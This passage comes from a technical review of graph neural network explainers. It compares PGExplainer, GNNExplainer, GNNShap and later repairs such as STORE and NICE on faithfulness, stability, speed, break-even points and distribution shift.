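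|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

PGExplainer has the higher score in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It loses only on Tree-Grid with the GCN.

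The table's scores may come from predictions that PGExplainer trained on, because the paper's algorithm trains it on "the set of instances to be explained". This wouldn't give away the answers, since PGExplainer never receives the motif edges, but it would make the table weaker evidence about new nodes. It is reassuring that some scores in the separate test on held-out instances were higher than these.

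The size of PGExplainer's lead also depends on the baseline. Luo and colleagues report a gain of up to 24.7%, the relative difference between 0.926 and 0.742 on BA-2motifs. A simple gradient-based method scored 0.773 on that dataset, and the gain over that score is about 20%. On MUTAG, another gradient-based method (0.783) and attention weights (0.765) did better than GNNExplainer.

GNNExplainer's four node-classification scores with the original GNN match those in Ying and colleagues' 2019 paper and appear to come from it. With the GCN, GNNExplainer scored 13 to 41 points lower on the same datasets. Luo and colleagues attribute the general fall in scores to the GCN being less accurate. That can't be the whole reason, because on BA-Shapes the GCN had a higher test accuracy than the original GNN (1.00 against 0.97), yet GNNExplainer still lost 18 points while PGExplainer improved to 0.999.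 GNNExplainer may have stopped before its masks converged, as the low learning rates discussed earlier would suggest, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

### Replications and repeat runs

Lars Holdijk, Maarten Boon, Stijn Henckens and Lysander de Jong rebuilt Luo and colleagues' PGExplainer in PyTorch for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020. Their replication supported the main claim that PGExplainer outperforms GNNExplainer. But they found that the original paper alone didn't give enough detail to reproduce the results, and they questioned whether its evaluation was a valid test of explanations.

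Luo and colleagues later used the replication's code for their GCN experiments, and *GNNX-BENCH* adapted it for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer. A flaw in that code could affect both the GCN scores above and the *GNNX-BENCH* results below, so the two are not fully independent.

Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times on each dataset. The standard deviation of its AUC was at most 0.021 with the original GNN, but it reached 0.084 on MUTAG with the GCN, so a single run in that setting could easily score 0.76 or 0.93.

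*LogicXGNN* (2025) found PGExplainer less stable. It used the official code to generate explanations as input for another method, and their quality was highly sensitive to the settings and the random seed. *GNNX-BENCH* compared PGExplainer's explanations across three seeds and found Jaccard similarities ranging from 0.38 on a protein dataset to 0.88 on AIDS. If each explanation had ten edges, two of them would share five or six on the protein dataset and nine or ten on AIDS. Two analysts who train PGExplainer separately on the same GNN may therefore get noticeably different explanations.

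### Why a high AUC can be misleading

A high explanation AUC shows faithfulness only if the GNN relies on the whole motif. If a GNN recognises a house motif from three of its six edges, a perfectly faithful explainer would rank those three first and give the other three the same low weight as the rest of the graph. Its AUC would be 0.75, because half of the motif's edges would outrank all edges outside the motif and the other half would tie with them. A program that searches the graph for houses without running the GNN would score 1.

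PGExplainer might partly work like that program, as the success of the linear explainer suggested.

On BA-2motifs, the GCN classified 95% of the test graphs correctly, and each graph's label depends only on whether it contains a house or a cycle. Yet the AUC was close to chance for both GNNExplainer (0.498) and PGExplainer (0.566). These low scores don't show whether both explainers failed or the GCN detects the motif through some effect on the graph that doesn't single out the motif's own edges.

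One check in the journal version does run the GNN. Luo and colleagues removed edges from BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, starting with those each explainer weighted most heavily, and measured the GNN's accuracy as they went. Accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's, so on these two graphs PGExplainer's advantage doesn't come only from scoring explanations against the motif.

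Comparing explanations with what experts expect has the same weakness as comparing them with a motif, because the GNN might have used something else. Luo and colleagues trained a GNN on the brain networks of 460 people and used PGExplainer to find which of 76 brain regions mattered to its predictions. They compared the result with a pattern that neuroscientists had found by conventional statistics. The rank correlation was 0.33, statistically significant but modest, and even a perfect correlation would only have shown that the explanation matched the neuroscience.

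Another approach is to remove the explanation edges from every graph and train a new GNN on what remains. When *GNNX-BENCH* did this, the new GNN was often about as accurate as the original, so the explanations had captured only part of the information that predicts the label. This is a finding about the data, because the original GNN may have ignored signals that the new one learned to use. But it also shows that edges outside the expected motif can predict the label, and when they do, the motif is a poor guide to what the GNN did.

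*Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* (2023) ran the opposite test on the 4,337 molecules of MUTAG, training a new GNN on the explanations alone. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both did poorly. The two best methods, RAGE and GSAT, train the explainer together with the GNN. The test may favour them unfairly, because a jointly trained selector can encode the label in its choice of subgraph, as in the previous section's example of green and violet nodes. A new GNN trained on those subgraphs could learn to decode the label.

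### Faithfulness on unseen molecules and networks

*GNNX-BENCH* compared explainers on real graph-classification datasets by their *sufficiency*, the share of graphs for which the GNN predicts the same label from the explanation alone as from the whole graph. The learned explainers trained on 80% of the graphs. The main results cover all the graphs, including the training graphs, but an appendix reports the learned explainers' results on the held-out test graphs alone.

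The two sets of results are similar, and PGExplainer was consistently worse than the other methods in both. If it did worse because it failed to generalise, it should have done well on the training graphs, which make up most of the main results. So its function seems to be a poor fit even for the graphs it trained on.

Sharing one function isn't necessarily the cause, since RCExplainer is also a learned explainer and did well on both the full datasets and the test graphs. It was one of the benchmark's two recommended methods, along with GNNExplainer, although no method was best on every dataset.

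On a small set of molecules, adding PGExplainer's next-ranked edges to an explanation also sometimes reduced its sufficiency, making the GNN less likely to reproduce the label. *GNNX-BENCH* attributes such drops to the difficulty of predicting an edge's effect, which depends on the edges already in the explanation. PGExplainer is poorly suited to handling this dependence because it gives each edge a fixed score and ranks edges by it.

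The benchmark tested these explainers only on whole graphs. In *GNNShap*, Akkas and Azad (2024) compared explainers on nodes from eight real networks. They trained PGExplainer on the networks' training nodes and measured fidelity on 100 test nodes that it hadn't trained on. GNNExplainer fitted a new mask to each test node.

Their own method, GNNShap, is also a per-instance explainer, but it estimates each edge's *Shapley value* instead of searching for a small sufficient subgraph. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. An edge's value is the average change in the prediction from adding the edge to those already present, over all the orders in which edges could be added.

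In the toy payment network, for instance, adding C–D raises account B's final number by 1 if B–C is already present and otherwise doesn't change it. B–C is added before C–D in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of C–D is 0.5. The values of B–C and A–B are 2.75 and 0.25. The three values add up to 3.5, the difference between B's final number with all the edges (4.5) and with none (1).

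Computing exact Shapley values for M edges requires running the GNN on all 2<sup>M</sup> subgraphs. GNNShap instead samples 10,000 or more subgraphs, runs the GNN on them in large batches, and fits a weighted linear model to the predictions. The linear model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Earlier Shapley methods sampled mostly very small and very large subgraphs, whereas GNNShap samples all sizes.

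The table gives GNNShap's results with 10,000 samples. Its fidelity− scores (lower is better) come from removing the 30% of edges ranked lowest, and its fidelity+ scores (higher is better) come from removing the ten edges ranked highest.

| Network | Fidelity−: GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GNNShap | Fidelity+: GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GNNShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
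| CiteSeer | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.167 |
| PubMed | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.228 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| Facebook | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.175 |
| Reddit | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.061 |
| ogbn-products | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.159 |

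Neither PGExplainer nor GNNExplainer is clearly more faithful. PGExplainer was better at finding the most important edges on seven of the eight networks and tied on the eighth, but on five of them GNNExplainer was better at finding edges the GNN didn't need. Fitting each node separately therefore doesn't give GNNExplainer a consistent advantage in faithfulness.

GNNShap beat both methods on every network and on both measures. The difference was largest on the two biggest networks. One of these, Reddit, has 115 million edges, and its test nodes' computation graphs averaged 7,238 edges even after Akkas and Azad limited the number of neighbours. Removing GNNShap's top ten edges there changed the predicted probability by 0.061 on average, while removing PGExplainer's top ten changed it by only 0.005. On ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products, the changes were 0.159 and 0.008.

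The comparison somewhat favours GNNShap. Akkas and Azad count any change in the probability, up or down, and recommend ranking edges by the absolute size of their Shapley values. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for edges that support the prediction, so they get no credit for leaving out an edge that counts against it. For a user worried about hindsight bias, though, including such edges is an advantage. Akkas and Azad also trained PGExplainer for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, whereas Luo and colleagues used 30 epochs at 0.003. PGExplainer is sensitive to its settings, so more tuning might have improved its scores, but probably not enough to close a twelvefold gap on Reddit and a twentyfold one on ogbn-products.

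### The time for one explanation

Luo and colleagues compare the speed of PGExplainer and GNNExplainer by counting operations. To explain an instance with |E| edges, PGExplainer computes one weight per edge, so the number of operations grows in proportion to |E|, written O(|E|). GNNExplainer processes all the edges again in each of its T epochs, so it needs O(T|E|) operations. By this count, PGExplainer should be about T times faster, or about 200 times faster if GNNExplainer runs for 200 epochs.

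Measured speed-ups vary widely around that figure. Luo and colleagues found PGExplainer 12 to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer with the original GNN, and 6 to 103 times faster with the GCN. In Akkas and Azad's tests, where GNNExplainer ran for 200 epochs, the speed-up ranged from 6 times on Coauthor-Physics to 241 times on Cora.

The operation count is a rough guide to running time because it leaves out fixed overhead. GNNExplainer took about one second per node on all eight networks. Its time was only 8% longer on Reddit than on CiteSeer, although Reddit's computation graphs were almost 290 times larger. At these sizes, most of the time apparently goes on starting each of the 200 GNN runs rather than processing edges.

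A per-instance explainer can avoid much of this overhead by running the GNN on many subgraphs at once. On Cora, GNNShap took 6.7 seconds to explain 100 nodes with 10,000 subgraphs each, compared with 519 seconds when it ran the subgraphs one at a time. With batching, GNNShap ran up to fifty times as many masked graphs per node as GNNExplainer and still finished 14 times faster. GNNExplainer can't batch its epochs this way because each starts from the previous one's weights, but it could in principle fit the masks of many nodes in parallel.

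GNNShap also drops edges that can't affect the prediction. For a two-layer GNN, other implementations often include every edge between nodes within two steps of the target, but a message between two nodes that are both two steps away never reaches the target. Removing these edges shrank the average computation graph by 59% on CiteSeer and 87% on Facebook.

### How many explanations repay the training?

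A learned explainer saves time overall only if it explains enough instances to make up for its training. If training takes $C$, one explanation takes $t_P$ with PGExplainer and $t_G$ with GNNExplainer, then PGExplainer is faster in total once the number of instances n satisfies

$$n > \frac{C}{t_G - t_P}$$

The journal version's timings with the original GNN give these break-even points:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per instance (ms) | PGExplainer, per instance (ms) | PGExplainer, with training (s) | Instances to break even |
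|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 690 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 27 |
| BA-2motifs | 935 | 80.1 | 9.9 | 12 |
| MUTAG | 410 | 9.7 | 42.6 | 107 |

On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer takes 640 milliseconds less per explanation than GNNExplainer, so it is faster overall from the eighth explanation on, even counting its 4.6 seconds of training. Explaining all 4,337 MUTAG molecules would take GNNExplainer about 30 minutes and PGExplainer about 85 seconds, half of it for training.

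These figures assume that the time "with training" is the total for one training run. Luo and colleagues list it under average times and don't say how many instances it covers. An average per instance seems unlikely for MUTAG, because training on all the molecules would then have taken 51 hours. It is more plausibly the total for a small training set. If so, a user who trains on more instances, perhaps to get a higher AUC, will need more explanations to break even.

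Akkas and Azad list training times separately, which makes the calculation for real networks cleaner. Their times for 100 test nodes also show when PGExplainer becomes faster than GNNShap.

| Network | PGExplainer training (s) | Nodes to break even with GNNExplainer | Nodes to break even with GNNShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 22.5 | 24 | about 360 |
| CiteSeer | 34.6 | 37 | about 1,100 |
| PubMed | 58.0 | 62 | about 1,600 |
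| Coauthor-CS | 1,832 | 2,033 | about 15,000 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 1,607 | 1,986 | about 5,500 |
| Facebook | 25.9 | 27 | about 170 |
| Reddit | 492 | 492 | about 280 |
| ogbn-products | 171 | 179 | about 460 |

Including training time, PGExplainer becomes faster overall than GNNExplainer at fewer than 100 explained nodes on four networks, but only at around 2,000 on the two co-authorship networks, where training took about half an hour. Reddit is the only network where PGExplainer overtakes GNNShap before it overtakes GNNExplainer, because GNNShap needs almost two seconds per node there.

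Tuning raises the break-even point against GNNExplainer. If a user tries ten combinations of settings on Cora, training takes ten times as long and the break-even point moves from 24 nodes to 235. The count also starts again whenever the GNN changes, because PGExplainer has to learn the new embeddings. At Cora's speeds, a bank that retrains its GNN every night and explains 20 flagged accounts a day would save time by using GNNExplainer. If it explained every account the GNN scored, PGExplainer would soon be faster.

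Speed alone is a weak reason to choose PGExplainer, though, because simple gradients are just as fast and need no training. Akkas and Azad also tested *saliency*, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each node's features. They scored each edge by averaging the values of its two nodes. Saliency explained 100 Cora nodes in 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.40 for a trained PGExplainer. It also had better fidelity+ than PGExplainer on seven of the eight networks and better fidelity− on six.

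## What makes a learned explainer fail on new nodes or graphs?

A learned explainer can fail because a new node or graph is unlike those it trained on. It can also fail on one that resembles them, either because the GNN's feedback during training was misleading or because no single function fits all the right explanations.

### New nodes unlike the training nodes

PGExplainer's network computes an edge's weight from embeddings alone, and it is trained only on the embeddings of the training instances. Suppose in a bank's older records, the accounts with disputes are exactly the accounts with many trading partners. The two rules from the earlier example, ω = 6d − 3 for disputes and ω = 6p − 3 for partners, then give the same logit on every training edge, so they have the same loss. The bank then opens a branch for wholesalers, who have many partners and no disputes. Even if the GNN relies only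 on disputes, PGExplainer may have learned the partner rule, and it would then highlight the wrong edges throughout the new branch.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, tested trained explainers on data that differ from the training data. They used two datasets from the GOOD benchmark. Cora is a citation network, split by the papers' number of links or by their words. Motif is a set of synthetic graphs, split by size or by the base graph around the motif. They define fidelity− as the share of predicted labels that change, so lower is better. The table covers *covariate shift*, in which the test data contain kinds of input that the training data lack.

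| Shift | Fidelity−: PGExplainer | GNNExplainer | Edges kept: PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links | 0.50 | 0.14 | 24% | 23% |
| Cora, words | 0.59 | 0.12 | 20% | 18% |
| Motif, base graph | 0.20 | 0.17 | 17% | 50% |
| Motif, size | 0.25 | 0.05 | 15% | 48% |

On Cora, PGExplainer and GNNExplainer kept about the same share of edges, but PGExplainer's explanations failed to preserve the label about four times as often. The Motif rows are less informative because GNNExplainer kept three times as many edges as PGExplainer there.

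We would expect this result if shift harms PGExplainer, but it doesn't show that shift is the cause. Zhang and colleagues give no score for PGExplainer on unshifted Cora, and PGExplainer also did worse than GNNExplainer in *GNNX-BENCH*, where the test graphs came from the same population as the training graphs. The only unshifted test in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments is of their own explainer, OPEN, on Motif. Its fidelity− there was 0.23, slightly worse than its 0.19 on graphs with new base structures.

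OPEN is designed to handle shifted inputs. It sorts the training graphs into clusters, or "environments", by their structure and node features. It then samples subgraphs in each environment, runs the GNN on them, and raises the probability of edges in subgraphs that preserve the prediction. It also combines graphs with node embeddings from other environments to imitate populations missing from the training data. In the four Cora tests, its fidelity− was between 0.27 and 0.33, against 0.50 to 0.59 for PGExplainer and 0.09 to 0.14 for GNNExplainer. OPEN closed a little over half of the gap between PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, although in one of the tests it kept nearly twice as many edges as PGExplainer.

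No published study appears to have trained one PGExplainer and scored it on both unseen instances from the same population and shifted ones, with a GNN that still predicts well on both. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a trained explainer loses under shift.

### A retrained GNN

Retraining the GNN changes the explainer's inputs even if the data stay the same. The numbers in an embedding have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with their weights leaves all the GNN's predictions unchanged. If d and p are swapped, an explainer that had learned 6d − 3 now computes 6p − 3. It then explains the same predictions with the wrong edges, and nothing in its output shows that anything has changed. A bank that only fine-tunes its GNN on recent data would change the embeddings less, but no study seems to have measured how long an old explainer remains usable.

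Training a new explainer each time avoids this problem, but the results may vary greatly. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained both the GNN and PGExplainer from scratch ten times. On BA-2motifs, the explanation AUC averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.33. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a spread that large means some runs scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. In Luo and colleagues' original experiments, which kept one GNN and varied only PGExplainer's random seed, the standard deviation was at most 0.021. The settings differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that much of the variation comes from differences between the trained GNNs.

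### Misleading feedback from the GNN

PGExplainer learns by running the GNN on weighted graphs and checking whether the prediction stays the same. But the GNN was trained on whole graphs in which every edge has a weight of 1. Chen, Ni and colleagues gave the motif edges of BA-2motifs graphs one weight and all other edges another, then measured the accuracy of a GCN trained on the unweighted graphs. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the GCN misclassified a graph with weights of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 elsewhere. A good explainer should produce weights close to these, so the training loss would penalise PGExplainer for a correct explanation.

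GNNExplainer gets the same faulty feedback, but PGExplainer stores the resulting errors in its shared parameters and repeats them in later explanations. When PGExplainer explains a new graph, it doesn't run the GNN on the masked version, so the errors go undetected.

Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, compared the GNN's embedding of the correct explanation alone with its embedding of the full graph. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.58 on BA-2motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG. It was 0.96 on Tree-Cycles, so the problem is less serious on some datasets.

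### Repairs that complete the graph

MixupExplainer puts the explanation back into a full-sized graph before the GNN sees it. To explain graph a, it picks another graph b at random, removes b's explanation, and joins what remains to a's explanation with a few random edges. If the two graphs share the same nodes, the mixed weights are

$$M_a^{\text{mix}} = \lambda M_a + (A_b - \lambda M_b)$$

where $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the masks of the two explanations, $A_b$ contains b's edges, and λ is a setting that is 1 by default. PGExplainer's AUC rose from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs and from 0.829 to 0.955 on BA-Community. On the other four standard datasets, it rose by at most 0.033.

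Zhang, Luo and Wei prove that the mixed graphs follow the same distribution as the originals if explanations and backgrounds occur independently. Molecules don't satisfy this condition, because an NO<sub>2</sub> group bonds only to certain atoms, and random joins can create molecules that can't exist. The method also needs a good mask for b. Early in training, the background may still contain b's motif, and the GNN then receives a graph with evidence for both labels.

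The tuning results make it even less clear why the method works. On BA-2motifs, the best AUC came at λ = 0.1. At that setting, a's explanation has weights of at most 0.1, while b's motif keeps weights of at least 0.9. The GNN therefore receives b nearly intact, which barely tests a's explanation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to the independence assumption and generate the background instead. Their ProxyExplainer uses a PGExplainer-style network to select the explanation, and two autoencoders, which are networks that compress and rebuild a graph. One autoencoder rebuilds the explanation, and the other generates a varied version of the background, the rest of the same graph. Together their outputs form a "proxy" graph. Training alternates between making the proxy resemble the original graph and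 using the GNN's prediction on the proxy to improve the explanation.

Neither repair, MixupExplainer or ProxyExplainer, improves on PGExplainer across all datasets. In Chen, Ni and colleagues' tests with a GCN, both scored higher than PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, MUTAG and a set of molecules with benzene rings, but lower on two other sets of molecules. On one of these, Alkane-Carbonyl, MixupExplainer scored 0.444, ProxyExplainer 0.678 and PGExplainer 0.778.

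These methods aren't designed for shifted populations either, since they pull the GNN's inputs towards the training data. In the four Cora tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the methods' fidelity− was between 0.53 and 0.63, about the same as PGExplainer's or slightly worse.

### STORE: explaining a surrogate

Chen, Ni and colleagues' own method, STORE, leaves the weighted graphs alone and trains a second GNN, the *surrogate*, that can cope with them. It works as follows:

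1. Train an explainer on the original GNN in the usual way.
2. Run the explainer on every training graph and mark its highest-ranked edges. The first round marks 90% of the edges, the second 70% and the third 50%.
3. Make a weighted copy of every graph, with random high weights on the marked edges and random low weights on the rest.
4. Train the surrogate to predict the correct labels of both the original graphs and the weighted copies.
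5. Train the explainer again, this time on the surrogate, and return to step 2.

The weights in step 3 come from two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, whose means differ by a chosen amount Δμ. Chen, Ni and colleagues set the spread so that a marked edge gets a lower weight than an unmarked one only once in a thousand draws. With Δμ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.11 and the means are about 0.75 for marked edges and 0.25 for unmarked ones. The share of marked edges shrinks gradually so that the surrogate never has to adapt to a very sparse graph all at once.

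The table shows PGExplainer's AUC before and after adding STORE, averaged over ten runs. GIN is another common type of GNN.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN with STORE | GIN | GIN with STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.791 |
| MUTAG | 0.533 | 0.774 | 0.489 | 0.657 |
| Benzene | 0.541 | 0.662 | 0.617 | 0.797 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.495 | 0.631 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.678 | 0.730 |

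Individual gains from STORE are uncertain. On BA-2motifs with the GCN, for example, the standard deviation was still 0.23. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the average rose in 46 of the 50 combinations of explainer, dataset and GNN that Chen, Ni and colleagues tested. Most of the benefit came in the first round. PGExplainer had a lower AUC with random weights that ignored the marked edges than with no surrogate, so getting the GNN used to weights isn't enough.

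A better explanation of the surrogate may not better explain the original GNN. The surrogate is trained on the dataset's labels, not on the original's predictions, so its training does not push it to make the same mistakes. The two models agreed on 94% of test graphs for BA-2motifs, 83% for Fluoride-Carbonyl and 80% for MUTAG. For one in five MUTAG molecules, then, STORE explains a different prediction from the one the user asked about.

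Even when the surrogate makes the same predictions as the original model, it may reach them differently. Chen, Ni and colleagues found that the original GCN stayed accurate on MUTAG when the expected chemical groups had low weights and the rest of the molecule had high ones. They suggest that the GCN may have relied on this background, and say the surrogate focuses more on the expected groups. If so, some of the gain in AUC on MUTAG comes from replacing a model that used the background with one that uses it less, and a faithful explanation of the original would have scored worse.

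Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the two models share an explanation, assuming that every graph has exactly one valid explanation and that both models are nearly as accurate as possible. The bound is tight only if the best possible error is close to zero. The GCN and its surrogate classify 77% and 79% of MUTAG test molecules correctly, so the proof gives little assurance there. The measured overlap is better evidence. The two models' explanations shared 73% of their combined edges on MUTAG and 82% on BA-2motifs. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested STORE only on graph classification.

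### Replacing messages with noise

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to multiplying messages by the mask weights. When they masked graphs using the correct explanations, the embeddings still moved away from those of the full graphs, so poor explanations can't be the only cause. Weights below 1 shrink the messages, and the shrinkage accumulates over the layers. In a linear GNN that passes on only its messages, if every edge has a weight of 0.5, the messages are half their normal length in the first layer, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. A change in the prediction may therefore reflect weakened messages rather than missing information.

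NICE replaces the lost part of each message with noise of the same strength:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

Here m is the original message, ρ is the edge's weight, and ε is a vector of the same length as m that points in a random direction. On average, the resulting message has the same squared length as m at any weight. GraphMask's learned baselines have a similar purpose, but NICE's noise needs no training.

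With a GIN, NICE had a higher AUC than PGExplainer on all eight sets of molecules tested. Its lead was 1.5 points on mutagenicity and 20 points on a task that depends on the number of rings. To turn its weights into scores, NICE averages gradients over 16 steps with 16 noise samples by default. This could require 256 runs of the GNN for each new graph, compared with one for PGExplainer.

Noise disturbs the GNN less than ordinary masks do, but that doesn't necessarily make the GNN's feedback more useful. Luo, Yin and colleagues compared the correct explanation with a random one of the same size on a task about the largest ring in a molecule. With ordinary masks, the prediction deteriorated by 0.36 for the correct explanation and 0.48 for the random one. With noise, the figures were 0.14 and 0.13, too close to tell the correct edges from random ones.

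### One function for every instance

PGExplainer minimises the total loss over its training instances, so it can explain a rare pattern worse in order to explain a common one better. Suppose 95 training molecules are mutagenic because of one chemical group and five because of another. If a change to the parameters lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of the 95 and raises it by 0.3 on each of the five, the total falls by 0.4. The explainer then does worse on future molecules that contain the rare group. A flexible network can avoid this trade-off if the embeddings clearly separate the two groups. Evidence on how often the trade-off occurs is lacking.

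Learned explainers can also fail on graphs with several possible explanations. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, consider labels that are positive if a graph contains at least one of several motifs. Suppose that either NO<sub>2</sub> or NH<sub>2</sub> makes a molecule mutagenic, and that an explanation may contain only two edges, enough for one group. The explainer has to keep NO<sub>2</sub> in a molecule that has only NO<sub>2</sub>, and NH<sub>2</sub> in one that has only NH<sub>2</sub>. In a molecule with both groups far apart, the embeddings around each group are the same as in the single-group molecules, because a GNN with L layers computes each node's embedding only from nodes within L steps. The explainer therefore keeps both groups and exceeds the two-edge limit. If it lowers its scores to stay within the limit, it fails on the molecules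 with one group.

From this, Huang and colleagues conclude that explainers like PGExplainer can't be optimal when a label has several motifs. One step in their proof is weak, because the budget limits only the average size of an explanation. If the motifs are rare enough, an explainer can keep all of them without exceeding it. The conclusion also depends on what "optimal" means. One motif is enough to reproduce the prediction, but the GNN may have responded to both. If it did, keeping both would be more faithful, and insisting on one would be another case of hindsight bias.

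To fix this, K-FactExplainer trains k networks like PGExplainer's, plus a selector that takes the embeddings of the whole graph and sets each network's weight. One network could learn to find NO<sub>2</sub> and another NH<sub>2</sub>, and the selector could give all the weight to one of them, but nothing forces it to. If it gives each network half the weight, the edges of both groups get a probability of 0.5, and the explainer still can't express "one or the other".

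To test the method, Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs, a set of 1,000 graphs with two labels and two motifs for each label. They selected the explainer's top-ranked edges, as many as there are edges in the largest motif, and calculated what share of each motif's edges had been selected. The score is the highest of these shares, so an explainer that splits its top edges between two motifs scores about half.

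| Explainer | Coverage of one motif | Explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 1 | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 3 | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Coverage rises steeply with k, as the theory predicts. AUC hardly changes, because it measures how highly an explainer ranks all motif edges, not whether it can select a single motif. The test doesn't report rare motifs separately, so it can't show whether PGExplainer neglects them.

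Extra networks also help when there is no choice between motifs. On BA-Community, raising k from 1 to 60 increased the AUC from 0.850 to 0.952. Huang and colleagues argue that the GNN's embeddings lose information and that several networks together make up for it. They support this by showing that k made almost no difference once they enlarged the embeddings from 20 numbers to 80. But the AUC with the larger embeddings was only about 0.90, below the 0.952 that 60 networks reached with the smaller ones. Additional networks also can't recover information that is missing from their inputs. They may instead be averaging out each other's training errors, which could account for some of the gain on BA-4motifs too.

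### The amortisation gap

The *amortisation gap* is how much worse a learned explainer scores on its objective than the best mask for the same instance:

$$\Delta_i = \mathcal{L}_i\big(m_\Psi(i)\big) - \min_m \mathcal{L}_i(m)$$

$\mathcal{L}_i(m)$ is the loss of mask m on instance i, and $m_\Psi(i)$ is the mask that the trained explainer computes. The average gap over the training instances shows how much using one function for all instances adds to the loss. Any additional gap on new instances shows how much failing to generalise adds. *GNNX-BENCH* found similar results for PGExplainer on training and test graphs, which suggests that the gap from using one function was the larger of the two there, although the benchmark measured whether predictions stayed the same and not the loss itself.

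The exact minimum is hard to find because the loss isn't convex. A practical check is to start from the learned mask and keep adjusting it for that instance alone. The drop in the loss is a lower limit on the gap between the learned mask's loss and the minimum.

Closing the gap can make an explanation better or worse. The table compares two earlier examples under the same loss, cross-entropy plus 0.2 per edge. One is account B in the payment network, and the other is the star with three x edges and two y edges from the counting task. For the star, we assume the GNN is practically certain of its answers, so a correct answer adds nothing to the loss.

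| Instance | Learned explainer keeps | Loss | Best mask keeps | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account B | all three edges | 0.80 | B–C and C–D | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Star | three x edges and two y edges | 1.00 | one x edge | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For account B, closing the gap removes A–B, which contributes little to the flag. For the star, it removes four of the five edges the GNN counted. The better explanation has the larger gap because the loss rewards hindsight bias. This fits GraphMask's results on the counting task, where the amortised version scored far higher than the non-amortised one.

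The GNN's feedback can also be misleading, because a mask fitted to one instance can exploit an odd response by the GNN to an unfamiliar weighted graph. A shared function has less freedom to do this, since the same exploit would have to work on many graphs. A small gap therefore indicates successful optimisation, but whether it also indicates a good explanation depends on the loss.

### Judging explanations by out-of-distribution generalisation

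Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a test of explanation quality in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that if an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, a new GNN that concentrates on that cause should perform better on data from a shifted distribution. The test does not rely on planted motifs or on the original GNN's response to a masked graph.

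The *Explanation-Generalization Score* (EGS) measures how much an explainer's output helps a GNN generalize to shifted data. To compute it, researchers divide each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight. They train an ordinary GNN on one part, run an explainer on it, and keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph. From these nodes they extract the most frequent connected pattern and mark every occurrence of it. They then train a new GNN on the same part, with a penalty for responding to unmarked nodes, and test both GNNs on the other parts. The EGS is the percentage by which the new GNN outperforms the ordinary one. If the ordinary GNN's accuracy is 0.80 and the new one's is 0.84, the score is 5%.

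The experiment used 11,200 trained models across two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers. With the known correct explanations and an attention-based GNN, the main results were all positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. Most explainers also helped on mutagenic molecules, but less than the correct explanations did. One gradient-based explainer made the new GNN worse on two of the four parts.

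Each score the paper reports is inflated because it is the highest of the results on the three remaining parts. If the explanations had no effect and the three results were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. With another type of GNN, two of the four scores for one molecular dataset were negative even with the correct explanations.

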